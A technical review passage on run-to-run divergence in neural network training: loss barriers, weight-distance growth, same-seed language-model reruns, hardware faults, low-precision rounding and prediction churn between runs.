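Fine-tuning small image classifiers resembles the late, stable part of a training run, as one would expect given that it starts from weights that already encode a great deal. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 for 75,000 steps on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it for 20,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. When fine-tuning started from the finished pre-trained network, perturbations of up to 1% produced almost no barrier, even at the first step. When it started from a checkpoint only 180 steps into pre-training, the barriers were closer to those of ordinary training. Going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse, so stability depends on the pair of tasks as well as the amount of pre-training.

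More pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning language models less stable. BERT is a transformer pre-trained on text and then fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether a sentence answers a question. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training on five tasks each. On two of these tasks, QNLI and RTE, the most heavily pre-trained checkpoint had the largest barriers. Despite this instability, it also performed best after fine-tuning, with 91% accuracy on QNLI compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint.

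OLMo-1B, a language model that generates text, showed a similar pattern when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps on school mathematics problems. They started from checkpoints taken after about 4 billion, 1.5 trillion or 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of pre-training, and the later checkpoints led to higher barriers. In both language models, as in the image classifiers, a perturbation early in fine-tuning had more effect than a late one.

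The third case is the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer design to images. Four models with 86 million to 632 million weights were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Two of them had the same size and the same pre-training on a large image collection, but one had then been trained further on a smaller collection. The model with the extra training had barriers about ten times higher. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to language models, but the comparison involves only one pair of models, and the extra training differed from the earlier training in more than length.

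Kwok and colleagues speculate that the long-trained models overfit their pre-training data and become brittle. In support, they note that the last BERT checkpoint was less accurate than the earlier ones on the two tasks before any fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because both tasks have two possible answers and all the accuracies were between 44% and 54%, close to guessing. Each fine-tuning test also averages only two runs. The tests do show that long pre-training doesn't guarantee stable fine-tuning, but they don't show why.

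Weight distance was correlated with barrier height in some of these experiments but not in others. Pairs of ResNets that ended further apart had higher barriers between them. For BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI, nearly all the final distances were between about 13 and 16, while the barriers varied by a factor of around a hundred. The distance between two such models is therefore almost useless for predicting whether they lie in the same valley.

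### Why the growth did not look exponential

Kwok and colleagues saw no exponential growth in weight distance over the 25,000 steps of ResNet training. Early saturation, coarse measurement and changing growth factors could each help explain this. Barriers did not grow exponentially either.

The best evidence for early saturation is that perturbations of different sizes produced nearly identical curves. For barriers the similarity can't have been complete, since halfway through training only the largest perturbations produced any. The table gives exact final distances for fine-tuning runs perturbed at the first step after full pre-training.

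| Size of perturbation | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10: final distance | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100: final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.41 | 67.98 |
| 0.1% | 39.46 | 68.05 |
| 1% | 40.41 | 70.73 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance by only 3% to 4%. Under the linear equation, the distance would have increased a thousandfold, so it must have left the linear regime at some point. The barriers were still 0.01 or less, which shows that the distance between two runs can grow exponentially until it saturates and the runs can still finish in the same valley.

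Applying the perturbation later did not reduce the distance much either. In the first case, a change of 0.001% made 2,000 steps into fine-tuning still led to a distance of 38.02. These runs are very stable as measured by barriers, but a verifier who compared the final weights would find a large gap after a tiny initial difference. These distances were measured at the end of 18,000 or more steps, so they do not measure the gap after a short segment.

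A growth factor that changes during training can't explain why the gap doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation. If the growth factor fell but the equation stayed linear, each curve would bend, but a larger perturbation would still give a proportionally larger gap throughout. Measuring the gap less often can't explain this alone either, because it doesn't change the gap's size.

Both could still explain why no exponential phase is visible. In the digit network of Jiménez-González and colleagues, that phase lasted about 30 steps, which would take up about 0.1% of the width of a 25,000-step plot. The distances in the ResNet plot also run up to about 75 on a linear axis, so a gap that grew a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5, would still look like zero. The plot rules out exponential growth through most of training, but not a short burst at the beginning.

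The similarity of the curves also gives a rough idea of how fast gaps would have to grow in such a burst. If gaps grew by a constant 1% per step until they saturated, a perturbation a thousand times smaller would reach the same distance about 700 steps later. At 3% per step, the delay would be about 230 steps, or 1% of the width of the plot. The curves are nearly indistinguishable, which suggests that gaps grow by at least a few per cent per step early on, if early saturation is the right explanation. This estimate is inferred from a plot, and $g$ was not measured directly.

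Growth factors probably did change after the burst, as they did in the small networks of Herrmann and colleagues. The later distances there, a mix of steady drift and random walk, followed the formula

$$\text{distance} \approx \sqrt{\alpha t^2 + \beta t}$$

where the first term is the drift, which dominates after many steps. If something similar happened in the ResNet, its distance curve would rise steadily for thousands of steps after an exponential phase too short to see. Measuring the distance at every one of the first few hundred steps, for several sizes of perturbation and on a logarithmic scale, would test this directly.

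### Late noise and the 2021 result

The drop in sensitivity seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's late-onset test, in which noise that began after 50 of 500 epochs still produced nearly the full spread in accuracy. A tenth of the way through training, the ResNet-20 had already become far less sensitive to small perturbations.

Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once and looked for a barrier, while Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end of training and measured how much the accuracy varied. Two other studies cover the remaining combinations of disturbance and measurement.

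| Disturbance | Barrier between the finished networks | Difference in their results |
|---|---|---|
| One small change | Kwok and colleagues: none from halfway on, unless the change is about 10% | Jordan: less disagreement the later the change |
| New noise at every later step | Frankle and colleagues: none if the noise starts after the first 1.5% to 20% of training | Summers and Dinneen: nearly the full spread of accuracy if it starts after 10% |

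The choice of measure alone can produce the apparent conflict. Frankle and colleagues applied continuing noise, as Summers and Dinneen did, but besides measuring the barriers they counted the test pictures that the two finished copies classified differently. For most of their networks, this number was about the same no matter when the noise began, even when it began late enough that the barriers had disappeared. The copies' weights also remained far apart. ResNet-20 copies made at step 2,000 ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travels over its whole training. A valley can evidently be wide enough to hold networks that make quite different mistakes.

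The kind of disturbance also matters. Kwok and colleagues compared the continuing noise from the experiment of Frankle and colleagues with a single perturbation the size of one training step on a different batch. The barriers from continuing noise were at least as high as those from the single perturbation. Using a different batch for one step shifted the weights by about 0.01 to 0.1. Ten thousand such shifts in unrelated directions would put two runs 1 to 10 apart, even if training never enlarged any of them.

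Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of disturbance in their language model. After 200 steps, updates in runs with different batch orders differed by about 1.43 times their length, almost exactly the √2 (about 1.41) expected for unrelated directions. After a single tiny change to the weights, the average difference was 0.51.

Barriers and disagreement are sometimes related, however. Frankle and colleagues also tested sparse networks, from which they had removed most of the weights. Copies of a sparse ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test pictures when there was a barrier between them, and on about 350 when there wasn't. The error rate also fell from about 11% to 8.5% when the barrier disappeared, but that explains only part of the drop in disagreement. As a share of the most disagreement possible at those error rates, it fell from about half to about a fifth.

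## Evidence from language model pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. It typically uses transformers, AdamW and 16-bit arithmetic, while most of the measurements so far come from small image classifiers trained with plain gradient descent or momentum. Few people repeat a pre-training run just to see whether it comes out the same, because each run takes so much computation. Chang and colleagues made two repeats of a run for a model with a billion weights, each taking about four days on eight GPUs, and tracked the weights. Their measurements are the most direct evidence of how far the earlier results apply to pre-training.

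### Same-seed reruns of a billion-weight model

The original run trained a public model for 69,369 steps on 100 billion tokens. The reruns used the same seed, data order, settings and bit-identical starting weights, but different GPUs and library versions. Chang and colleagues also made three short runs from the same starting weights and compared them at each of the first 100 steps. The table gives the distance between runs relative to the length of the weight vector. The first two rows come from the short runs and the others from the full ones.

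| Step | Relative distance between same-seed runs | Share of the distance between different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000025 | Almost zero |
| 100 | 0.019 to 0.020 | About 1.4% |
| 2,500 | About 1.2 | 85% to 86% |
| 69,369 (end) | 1.32 to 1.34 | 93.5% to 94.4% |

After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight arrays differed between runs. At step 100, runs on separate machines were at most 7% further apart than runs on the same machine. Chang and colleagues suspect that the gradient calculation for attention causes the differences, but they did not isolate it.

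Between steps 1 and 100 the gap grew about 7,600-fold. If this growth came entirely from amplifying the first difference, $g$ would average 1.09. But each step also added new noise, and that noise would have grown if the learning rate was still rising. If the errors are independent and the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number, the noise formula needs a $g$ of only about 1.05 to produce the observed gap. Without any amplification, the same assumptions give a gap of only 0.0015, so rounding noise alone probably doesn't explain the observed gap. A growth factor between 1.05 and 1.09 is well below the 1.39 and 1.97 measured in small networks at high learning rates, but it fits the few per cent per step that the ResNet curves of Kwok and colleagues suggested.

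Growth then slowed sharply. From step 100 to step 2,500, the gap grew about 60-fold, an average of 0.17% per step. This short burst followed by a slow approach to a limit is a pattern that the ResNet plots suggested but did not show clearly. The whole pattern took up only 3.6% of training. A smaller model with 150 million weights behaved similarly. By step 1,250, its same-seed runs were 1.12 apart, compared with 1.41 for different seeds. So these language models resemble the image classifiers more than the image generator, whose same-seed copies mostly stayed close together.

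The reruns are little help in measuring sensitivity late in training, because the runs had already separated by then. Measuring it requires copying a model partway through training, as Liu and colleagues did with their small language model. They found that the model's sensitivity did not fall steadily during training.

### Why equal loss does not show equal weights

A loss is a single number, and a billion weights can change in a great many ways without changing it much. For a small gap $d$ between two runs, the difference in loss on the same data is approximately

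$$L(w + d) - L(w) \approx \nabla L \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

The first term depends only on the part of the gap that lies along the gradient. If the gap points in a random direction in a billion-dimensional space, that part is typically about 1/32,000 of the gap's length. With a gradient of length 1, a gap of length 0.01 changes the loss by about 3 × 10⁻⁷, plus a curvature term that is small if most directions are nearly flat. A log that prints four digits would show no difference. In Chang and colleagues' short runs, the weights differed from step 1, but the printed gradient norm first differed at steps 4 to 6 and the printed loss at steps 7 to 26.

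Once the gap is large, the approximation fails, but the losses still agree because many different sets of weights predict text about equally well, and training finds one of them on either trajectory. After step 10,000, the held-out loss of the two full reruns stayed within 0.011 of the average for three models with different seeds. Those three models differed from that average by up to 0.008. Loss therefore could not distinguish a rerun from a model trained from an unrelated seed, or either of them from an exact copy with a little measurement noise.

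Averages also hide some real differences. When two same-seed runs of the 150-million-weight model were compared on eleven text collections, the largest difference in perplexity on any one collection ranged from 2.6% to 15.6% between steps 1,250 and 7,500.

### Weight drift after hardware faults

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that hardware faults made the weights of paired training runs drift apart even while their losses matched. They obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for sometimes returning wrong results. Each machine trained a 32-layer transformer alongside a healthy one, with the same data and a fixed order of operations. Healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from a fault.

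They first copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step, which prevented errors from building up. In the worst case, the faults changed a step's gradient by 5.1% of its length. On most machines, the largest change was under 2%. They then stopped copying and let each pair of runs continue separately. The loss curves stayed nearly identical, but the weights kept moving further apart.

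Most of the gaps grew at similar rates, even though the faults differed widely in size and frequency. One machine made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights quickly diverged from the healthy copy's. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss surface influences the drift more than the faults do. This resembles the ResNet result, where perturbations of very different sizes led to nearly the same distance. But the faults could recur, so the curves mix amplification with new errors and don't give a value for $g$.

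They also conclude that the runs were heading for different minima, but weight distance alone cannot establish this, as Kwok and colleagues showed with fine-tuned image classifiers. The pre-training test did not include a pair of runs with different seeds, which would have shown how far apart unrelated runs would be.

The effect of an error can depend on where it enters as well as on its size. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults acted like harmless numerical noise, and others caused lasting differences in the weights. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found lasting deviations after faults in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. Such faults can be far larger than rounding errors, so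 these experiments don't show that rounding in the same place would be equally harmful.

### Spread across seeds

Language models trained with different seeds reach similar scores but often give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, over 143,000 training steps. It measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had only just begun to give non-random answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

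Only two of the fifty runs had clearly unusual accuracy. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden spikes in their loss. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the batches, so the experiment shows how much unrelated runs differ, but it does not show the effect of rounding.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas tried to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of randomness during training, using a model with 163 million weights trained on 3.26 billion tokens. He changed the seed for everything in one set of runs, only the starting weights in another, and only the randomness of the training loop, mainly dropout, in a third. Thomas concluded that most of the variation came from the starting weights.

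| What changed | Final test losses | SD as published | SD recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.692, 3.673, 3.654 | 0.0155 | 0.0190 |
| Starting weights | 3.681, 3.674, 3.664 | 0.0121 | 0.0085 |
| Training loop | 3.692, 3.681, 3.681 | 0.0087 | 0.0061 |

The published variances in the last two rows were mistakenly left as sums of squared deviations, not divided by the number of runs. The last column corrects this and uses the usual formula for small samples, which divides by one less than the number of runs.

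In Thomas's experiment, the starting weights produced only 1.4 times as much spread as the training loop. With three runs in each set, a ratio of 1.4 or more would occur by chance about a third of the time if both sources mattered equally. The sets also share some runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, with five runs per set, found about the same spread from starting weights as from data order. So Thomas's experiment isn't good evidence that language models are insensitive to what happens after initialisation.

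The study has no runs that differ only in rounding, because an exact repeat of the baseline gave bit-identical weights. That repeat ran more than a month later on a different machine of the same type, without the settings that force repeatable arithmetic. By contrast, the same-seed runs of Chang and colleagues diverged at step 1, even on a single machine. Whether ordinary training software gives repeatable results evidently depends on which routines it uses.

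In other cases, rounding can change the final loss about as much as changing the seed did in Thomas's experiment. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports loss differences of up to about 0.02, or about 2% in perplexity, between reruns of one configuration with the same seed. Those models are unusual because they have binary weights, and rounding could even determine whether some of the less stable runs stalled.

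### How low-precision formats affect the starting gap

BF16 rounds 65,536 times more coarsely than 32-bit arithmetic. Common 8-bit floating-point formats are coarser still. They have two or three fraction bits, so neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.25 or 0.125 apart, respectively.

The gap between the weights doesn't have to grow by the same factor. Many trainers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for the large matrix products but store the weights in 32 bits. A rounding error then reaches a weight only through its gradient, multiplied by the learning rate. For example, changing a BF16 gradient of about 0.02 by its last bit moves the weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in a plain gradient step at a learning rate of 0.0003. That is about 80 times the last bit of a 32-bit weight near 0.0067. If the weight itself were stored in BF16, the smallest possible difference would be 3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly a thousand times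 larger than the change from the gradient.

If the gap between two runs grows by a factor of 1.05 to 1.09 per step, starting with a gap 80 times larger makes it reach a given size about 50 to 90 steps sooner. That difference is large in a 100-step replay but negligible over a full training run.

The size of the effect is easiest to see in finished models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) examines cases where two types of GPU chose different next tokens from the same text. In BF16, the top token's median lead over the runner-up in these cases was 0.125 in log-probability. With a higher-precision method, the median was between 0.00001 and 0.00007, so the hardware could change the choice only when the two tokens were almost exactly tied. These results come from inference, but training performs the same kind of calculation at every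 step.

Changing how attention is computed can also create the gap. FlashAttention, a widely used routine, computes attention in small blocks and rescales the partial results, which is mathematically equivalent to the ordinary method. Golden, Hsia and colleagues compared both methods with a 64-bit reference in *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024). In BF16, the largest error was roughly ten times greater with FlashAttention. The difference between the two methods grew with sequence length and shrank with larger blocks, which need less rescaling.

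They then trained a text-to-image model with each routine and found that the weights moved steadily apart. The gap grew no faster than the gap between runs with different starting weights, and it was two to five times smaller than the gap between 16-bit and 32-bit training.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about weight distance than they seem, because they rely on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the values in one collection must shift to match those in another. If it treats the weights as a collection of values, rearranging them makes no difference, so two unrelated networks can score as very close. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) provides a more direct test by tracking the ordinary distance between two transformers trained to imitate the same teacher, one with FlashAttention and one without. The two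 diverged even though they received the same inputs.

Rounding errors can ruin a training run. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces an explosion in the loss to FlashAttention in a single layer. Using ordinary attention in that layer restored stability, and so did rewriting one term of the gradient calculation in a mathematically equivalent form. If a prover used one form and a verifier used the other, one run could train normally while the other failed.

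### More chips, larger batches and longer warm-up

Large runs use thousands of chips, and Ma and colleagues cite 16,000 GPUs for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. Dividing the work among more chips creates more possible orders of addition and can change where rounding happens. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) explains the rounding change for models in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A GPU usually adds the outputs of its own experts in 32 bits, then sends the partial sum to other GPUs in BF16. The number of GPUs therefore determines which sums get rounded to 16 bits.

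In reinforcement learning tests, rounding on each of two to eight GPUs made the average error 1.25 to 1.44 times as large as rounding once. The arithmetic is the same in pre-training, so using more GPUs may make a mismatch almost certain without making each error much larger.

Large batches and a longer warm-up could both reduce $g$ in language models, because large batches vary less from step to step and a longer warm-up reduced sensitivity in the ResNet. However, the ResNet results on batch size were contradictory, and AdamW increased sensitivity there. Large batches alone evidently don't keep early growth small, since the billion-weight model of Chang and colleagues used about 1.4 million tokens per step and its gap still grew thousands of times larger in the first 100 steps.

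### Bit-exact runs and missing measurements

Several developers have avoided the problem by making large-scale training repeatable. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes making every calculation and every exchange between chips deterministic on a system of tens of thousands of accelerators. Repeating any training step then gave the same loss down to the last bit. For a related model, the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes matching the order of addition in two ways of distributing experts, so that switching between them left the loss unchanged. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports repeatable training routines with minimal slowdown.

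Losses that match bit for bit over many steps are much stronger evidence that two runs have equal weights than losses that match to four digits. Comparing the weights or their hashes is more direct. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare fingerprints of intermediate results in *OpGuard* because loss and gradient norms are too noisy to show where two runs first diverge. Their system has found more than twenty faults in production training at ByteDance. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps of their bit-exact run.

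These projects show that a laboratory can remove numerical noise at scale. They don't report how far apart the weights of two runs would move if the noise remained. Nobody has published a growth factor, a reproduction error or a distance between same-seed runs for a complete pre-training run at the scale of today's leading models. Repeating even a mid-sized run takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for a single model with 7 billion weights.

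The evidence at a billion weights is also incomplete. No one has published how far the weights had moved from their starting values by step 100, so it is unclear whether the gap of 0.02 was still growing freely or was already close to its limit. Nor has anyone published loss barriers between same-seed reruns, growth factors from a series of later checkpoints, or a comparison of growth across number formats, batch sizes and warm-up lengths.

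Some of the missing distances would be easy to compute. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a partial rerun of a public model from the same starting weights. Ai2 says the rerun did not reproduce the original exactly. Checkpoints from both runs are available at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. But if these runs separate as quickly as those of the model Chang and colleagues reran, even step 10,000 is too late to show the rapid growth.

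## Prediction churn between runs that differ only in numerical noise

Prediction churn measures how often the models from two training runs give different answers. Users will notice that the runs diverged only when the answers differ. Rounding noise alone can make churn about as large as the error rate, even when the two models' scores are nearly identical.

### What churn measures

The churn between two classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ is the share of $n$ inputs to which they give different labels:

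$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,f_1(x_i) \neq f_2(x_i)\,]$$

Each term is 1 if the two labels for input $x_i$ differ and 0 if they match. The calculation needs only the two models' outputs, not the correct answers. Zhuang and colleagues use the same definition.

Accuracy limits churn only loosely. Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of the pictures in a test set correctly. The churn between them can be anywhere from 0, if they give the same wrong labels to the same pictures, to 20%, if they fail on entirely different pictures. Rounding noise caused 10.5% churn in the 14-layer ResNet, slightly more than half that maximum.

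That figure also limits how far the two networks' mistakes overlap. If both are wrong on a share $s$ of the pictures, exactly one is right on 20% − 2$s$, and they may give different wrong labels on some of the share $s$. A churn of 10.5% requires $s$ to be between 4.75% and 9.5%, so at least about half of each network's mistakes are on pictures the other also gets wrong.

Some churn does no harm. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) counts only negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, and leaves out corrections and changes from one wrong label to another. In the example, the models are equally accurate, so negative flips and corrections each make up the same share of the pictures, between 0.5% and 5.25%. With only two classes, a prediction can't change from one wrong label to another, so negative flips make up exactly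 half the churn between equally accurate models.

Churn can differ sharply from the other measures of divergence. It is never smaller than the gap in accuracy between two runs, but it can be high even when their accuracies are equal. Networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can be far apart in weights but have no churn. Most of the copies that Frankle and colleagues compared disagreed about as often whether or not a loss barrier separated them. Networks with similar internal representations can still predict different labels, because a small difference can change the answer when two classes are nearly tied.

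### Rounding noise on different chips

Zhuang and colleagues separated chosen randomness, which they call algorithmic noise, from hardware and software noise, which they call implementation noise. They trained networks with both kinds, with each kind alone, and with neither. Each average covers ten networks, or five for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test pictures.

On ImageNet, 50-layer ResNets that shared all their seeds and differed only in numerical noise averaged 76.60% accuracy. Networks with different seeds and repeatable arithmetic averaged 76.61%. Yet two networks with the same seeds labeled 14.68% of the test images differently, or about 7,300, compared with 14.89% for two networks with different seeds.

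In most of the smaller networks, implementation noise caused somewhat less churn than algorithmic noise and left the final weights closer together. As in Summers and Dinneen's tests, both kinds together raised a ResNet's churn little or not at all above the level from one kind alone.

The experiments covered three NVIDIA GPU models and Google's TPU, a chip built for neural networks. Among the GPUs, the V100 produced the most churn from implementation noise. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to its 5,120 cores, compared with 3,584 and 3,072 in the other two, because more parallel work allows numbers to be added in more orders. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the experiments included only three GPU models, which also differ in other ways. Using one GPU's special units for matrix products made little difference, because the ordinary cores still carried out some of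 the operations.

TPUs repeat a computation exactly, so only the seeds varied between the TPU runs. Churn was a little lower than on GPUs, but accuracy varied just as much. The researchers then put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch and changed only their order between runs. The exact gradient doesn't depend on that order, but the trained networks still gave different predictions because the TPU added the same numbers in a different order.

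Making GPU training repeatable increased GPU time by between 1% and 111% for ten common networks. In the worst case, training a small network with large filters on an older GPU took about 7.5 times the normal GPU time.

### Why good luck on a test set does not last

The first version of Jordan's variance paper, titled *Calibrated Chaos*, called the variance between runs harmless and inevitable. The argument for "harmless" starts from 60,000 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs with different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best was 1.4 percentage points above the worst.

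To test whether some seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 pictures and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The quarter of the networks that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. A developer who trains many times and keeps the best scorer is therefore mostly selecting for luck on those particular pictures. This holds only for long training. After four epochs, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

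After long training, whether a run misclassifies one picture is almost independent of whether it misclassifies another. Each picture has its own probability of being misclassified by a random run. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be expected to classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

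A simplified test set shows how this produces both churn and stable accuracy. Suppose that every run labels 8,000 of 10,000 pictures correctly, while each of the other 2,000 has two plausible labels and every run picks one at random with equal probability. Average accuracy is then 90%, its standard deviation is 0.22 points, and two runs disagree on 10% of the pictures. These values are very close to those Summers and Dinneen measured for rounding noise. With a million pictures of the same kind, the standard deviation would fall to 0.022 points, but the churn would still be 10%.

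The argument for "inevitable" rests on calibration. A training method is calibrated in this sense if, among the inputs that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. Take a task with two answers, yes and no, and consider the inputs to which a share $q$ of runs answer yes. If the method is calibrated, yes is the correct answer for a share $q$ of these inputs. A random run is wrong if it answers yes when the truth is no, or the reverse:

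$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Two random runs disagree if the first answers yes and the second no, or the reverse, which is equally likely. For a calibrated method, churn averaged over all inputs therefore equals the error rate, and the same holds with more than two classes. A calibrated method that makes any errors must have churn, and it can reduce churn while staying calibrated only by making fewer errors.

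For two-class tasks, Jordan also derives the variance in accuracy between runs on a test set of $n$ inputs. If the runs don't differ in true quality, this variance is the error rate divided by $2n$. The formula predicted the measured spread very accurately across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

The 14-layer ResNet fits the rule about churn well, with an error rate of about 10% and a churn of 10.5%. The ImageNet networks of Zhuang and colleagues do not fit it, because their error rate was 23.4% and their churn was only about 14.7%. Runs of those networks agreed with each other much more often than they were right. Calibration explains why churn can be substantial even when accuracy is stable, but the error rate is not a reliable estimate of churn for every network.

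### Individual answers and small groups

Even when two models have nearly equal average quality, a rounding error can change an individual person's result. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) raises this problem for medical models, where relying on a single model means that the random seed determines some patients' results. It notes that a higher error rate leaves more room for conflicting predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found churn even among correctly classified pictures in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though it was higher among misclassified ones.

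Zhuang and colleagues argue that noise also affects some groups more than others. They trained networks to recognise a yes-or-no attribute in celebrity photographs and measured the miss rate, the share of faces with the attribute that a network missed. When runs differed only in implementation noise, the standard deviation of the miss rate was 0.45 percentage points for all faces, 0.94 for older people and 1.61 for men (3.6 times the overall figure).

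Much of this may come from the groups being small. Of the 24,267 training faces with the attribute, only 1,387 belonged to men and 4,037 to older people. If the test set has similar proportions and errors are independent, group size alone would make the miss rate vary 4.2 times as much for men as for everyone, and 2.5 times as much for older people. The measured ratios, 3.6 and 2.1, are slightly lower, so they aren't evidence that rounding noise makes the network's underlying quality less stable for these groups.

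The same caution applies to individual classes. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy on a single class varied up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100. Each class has a tenth of the test images in CIFAR-10 and a hundredth in CIFAR-100, so independent errors would give typical ratios of about 3 and 10. The CIFAR-100 figure is raised further because it is the largest of 100 estimates, each based on ten runs.

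The variation still matters to anyone who audits a single model. Two runs with the same seeds would typically differ by about 2.3 points in the men's miss rate on this test set, so an auditor could reach different conclusions about them. A larger sample of other men wouldn't change whether the network recognises the attribute in an individual man's photograph, which is what matters to him.

Runs can also differ in true quality when the test data are unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNets on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of pictures. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet pictures but 0.18 to 0.26 points for three unusual collections, including one of sketches. Some runs might likewise be truly worse for a group that is rare in the training data, but neither study tests this.

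The two positions are therefore compatible. On familiar data, long training runs have almost the same average accuracy, so someone who cares only about that has little reason to prefer one run. But for a substantial share of individual inputs, the prediction still depends on which run is chosen.

### Fine-tuned language models

Most measurements of churn in fine-tuned language models compare runs with different seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of rounding. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a transformer similar to BERT, with five seeds per task. The table gives the average error rate and the average churn over the ten pairs of runs for five tasks that each have two possible answers.

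| Task | Error rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 15.0% | 5.2% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| MultiRC (is a proposed answer about a text correct?) | 21.0% | 23.8% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 26.8% | 32.4% |

On the first three tasks, churn is well below the error rate, so the models share many of their mistakes, probably because they all start from the same pre-trained weights. On MultiRC and COPA, churn is higher than the error rate. Accuracy also varies much more between seeds on these two tasks, so some of the disagreement probably comes from fine-tuning runs that were less accurate overall.

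The argument that variance is harmless doesn't apply to every fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can produce models of different quality. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test data was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from real differences in quality.

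Chang and colleagues' reruns of billion-weight models come closer to isolating the effect of rounding. After pre-training, they gave every model the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, recorded how often the model did not refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between models. They corrected the correlations for random sampling, which makes even two identical models look different.

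Two models built on the same pre-trained network correlated at 0.985, even though their further training presented the examples in a different order. Models from different pre-training seeds correlated at 0.814. Reruns of pre-training with the same seed correlated at 0.844 on average with the original and with each other, only 18% of the way from 0.814 to 0.985. On harmless prompts, same-seed reruns were no more alike than models with different seeds (0.82 compared with 0.85).

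These are correlations between rates, so they can't be converted into a percentage of changed answers, but they suggest that repeating pre-training with the same seed preserves little of what is particular to a model's responses. Reordering the examples in the much shorter training that follows changes these responses far less.

A further complication in measuring churn in generated text is that the same weights can produce different text on different types of GPU. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, changing the number of GPUs or the batch size can have the same effect. A fair comparison therefore requires first comparing one model with itself, then running both models on the same hardware with the same batches. It also requires defining what counts as a changed answer. One different word early on usually alters the rest of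 the text, so counting every non-identical response as changed would exaggerate the difference in meaning.

### Methods that reduce churn

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) proves that replacing a deployed model with one from another run of the same random training procedure doesn't change the expected churn against a later model. Reducing churn requires combining several models or changing the training.

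Ensembling averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. If their random differences are independent, averaging $K$ networks divides the spread of the predictions by $\sqrt{K}$. Two ensembles of two networks should then differ by 29% less than two single networks, and two ensembles of five by 55% less. The drawback is that every network has to process every input.

In codistillation, two networks train at the same time, each learning partly to match the other's predictions. The developer then deploys only one, so only one has to run after training. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) tested this on Criteo, a data set of online advertisements. It measured the average difference in predicted probability between two retrained models, not the share of changed labels.

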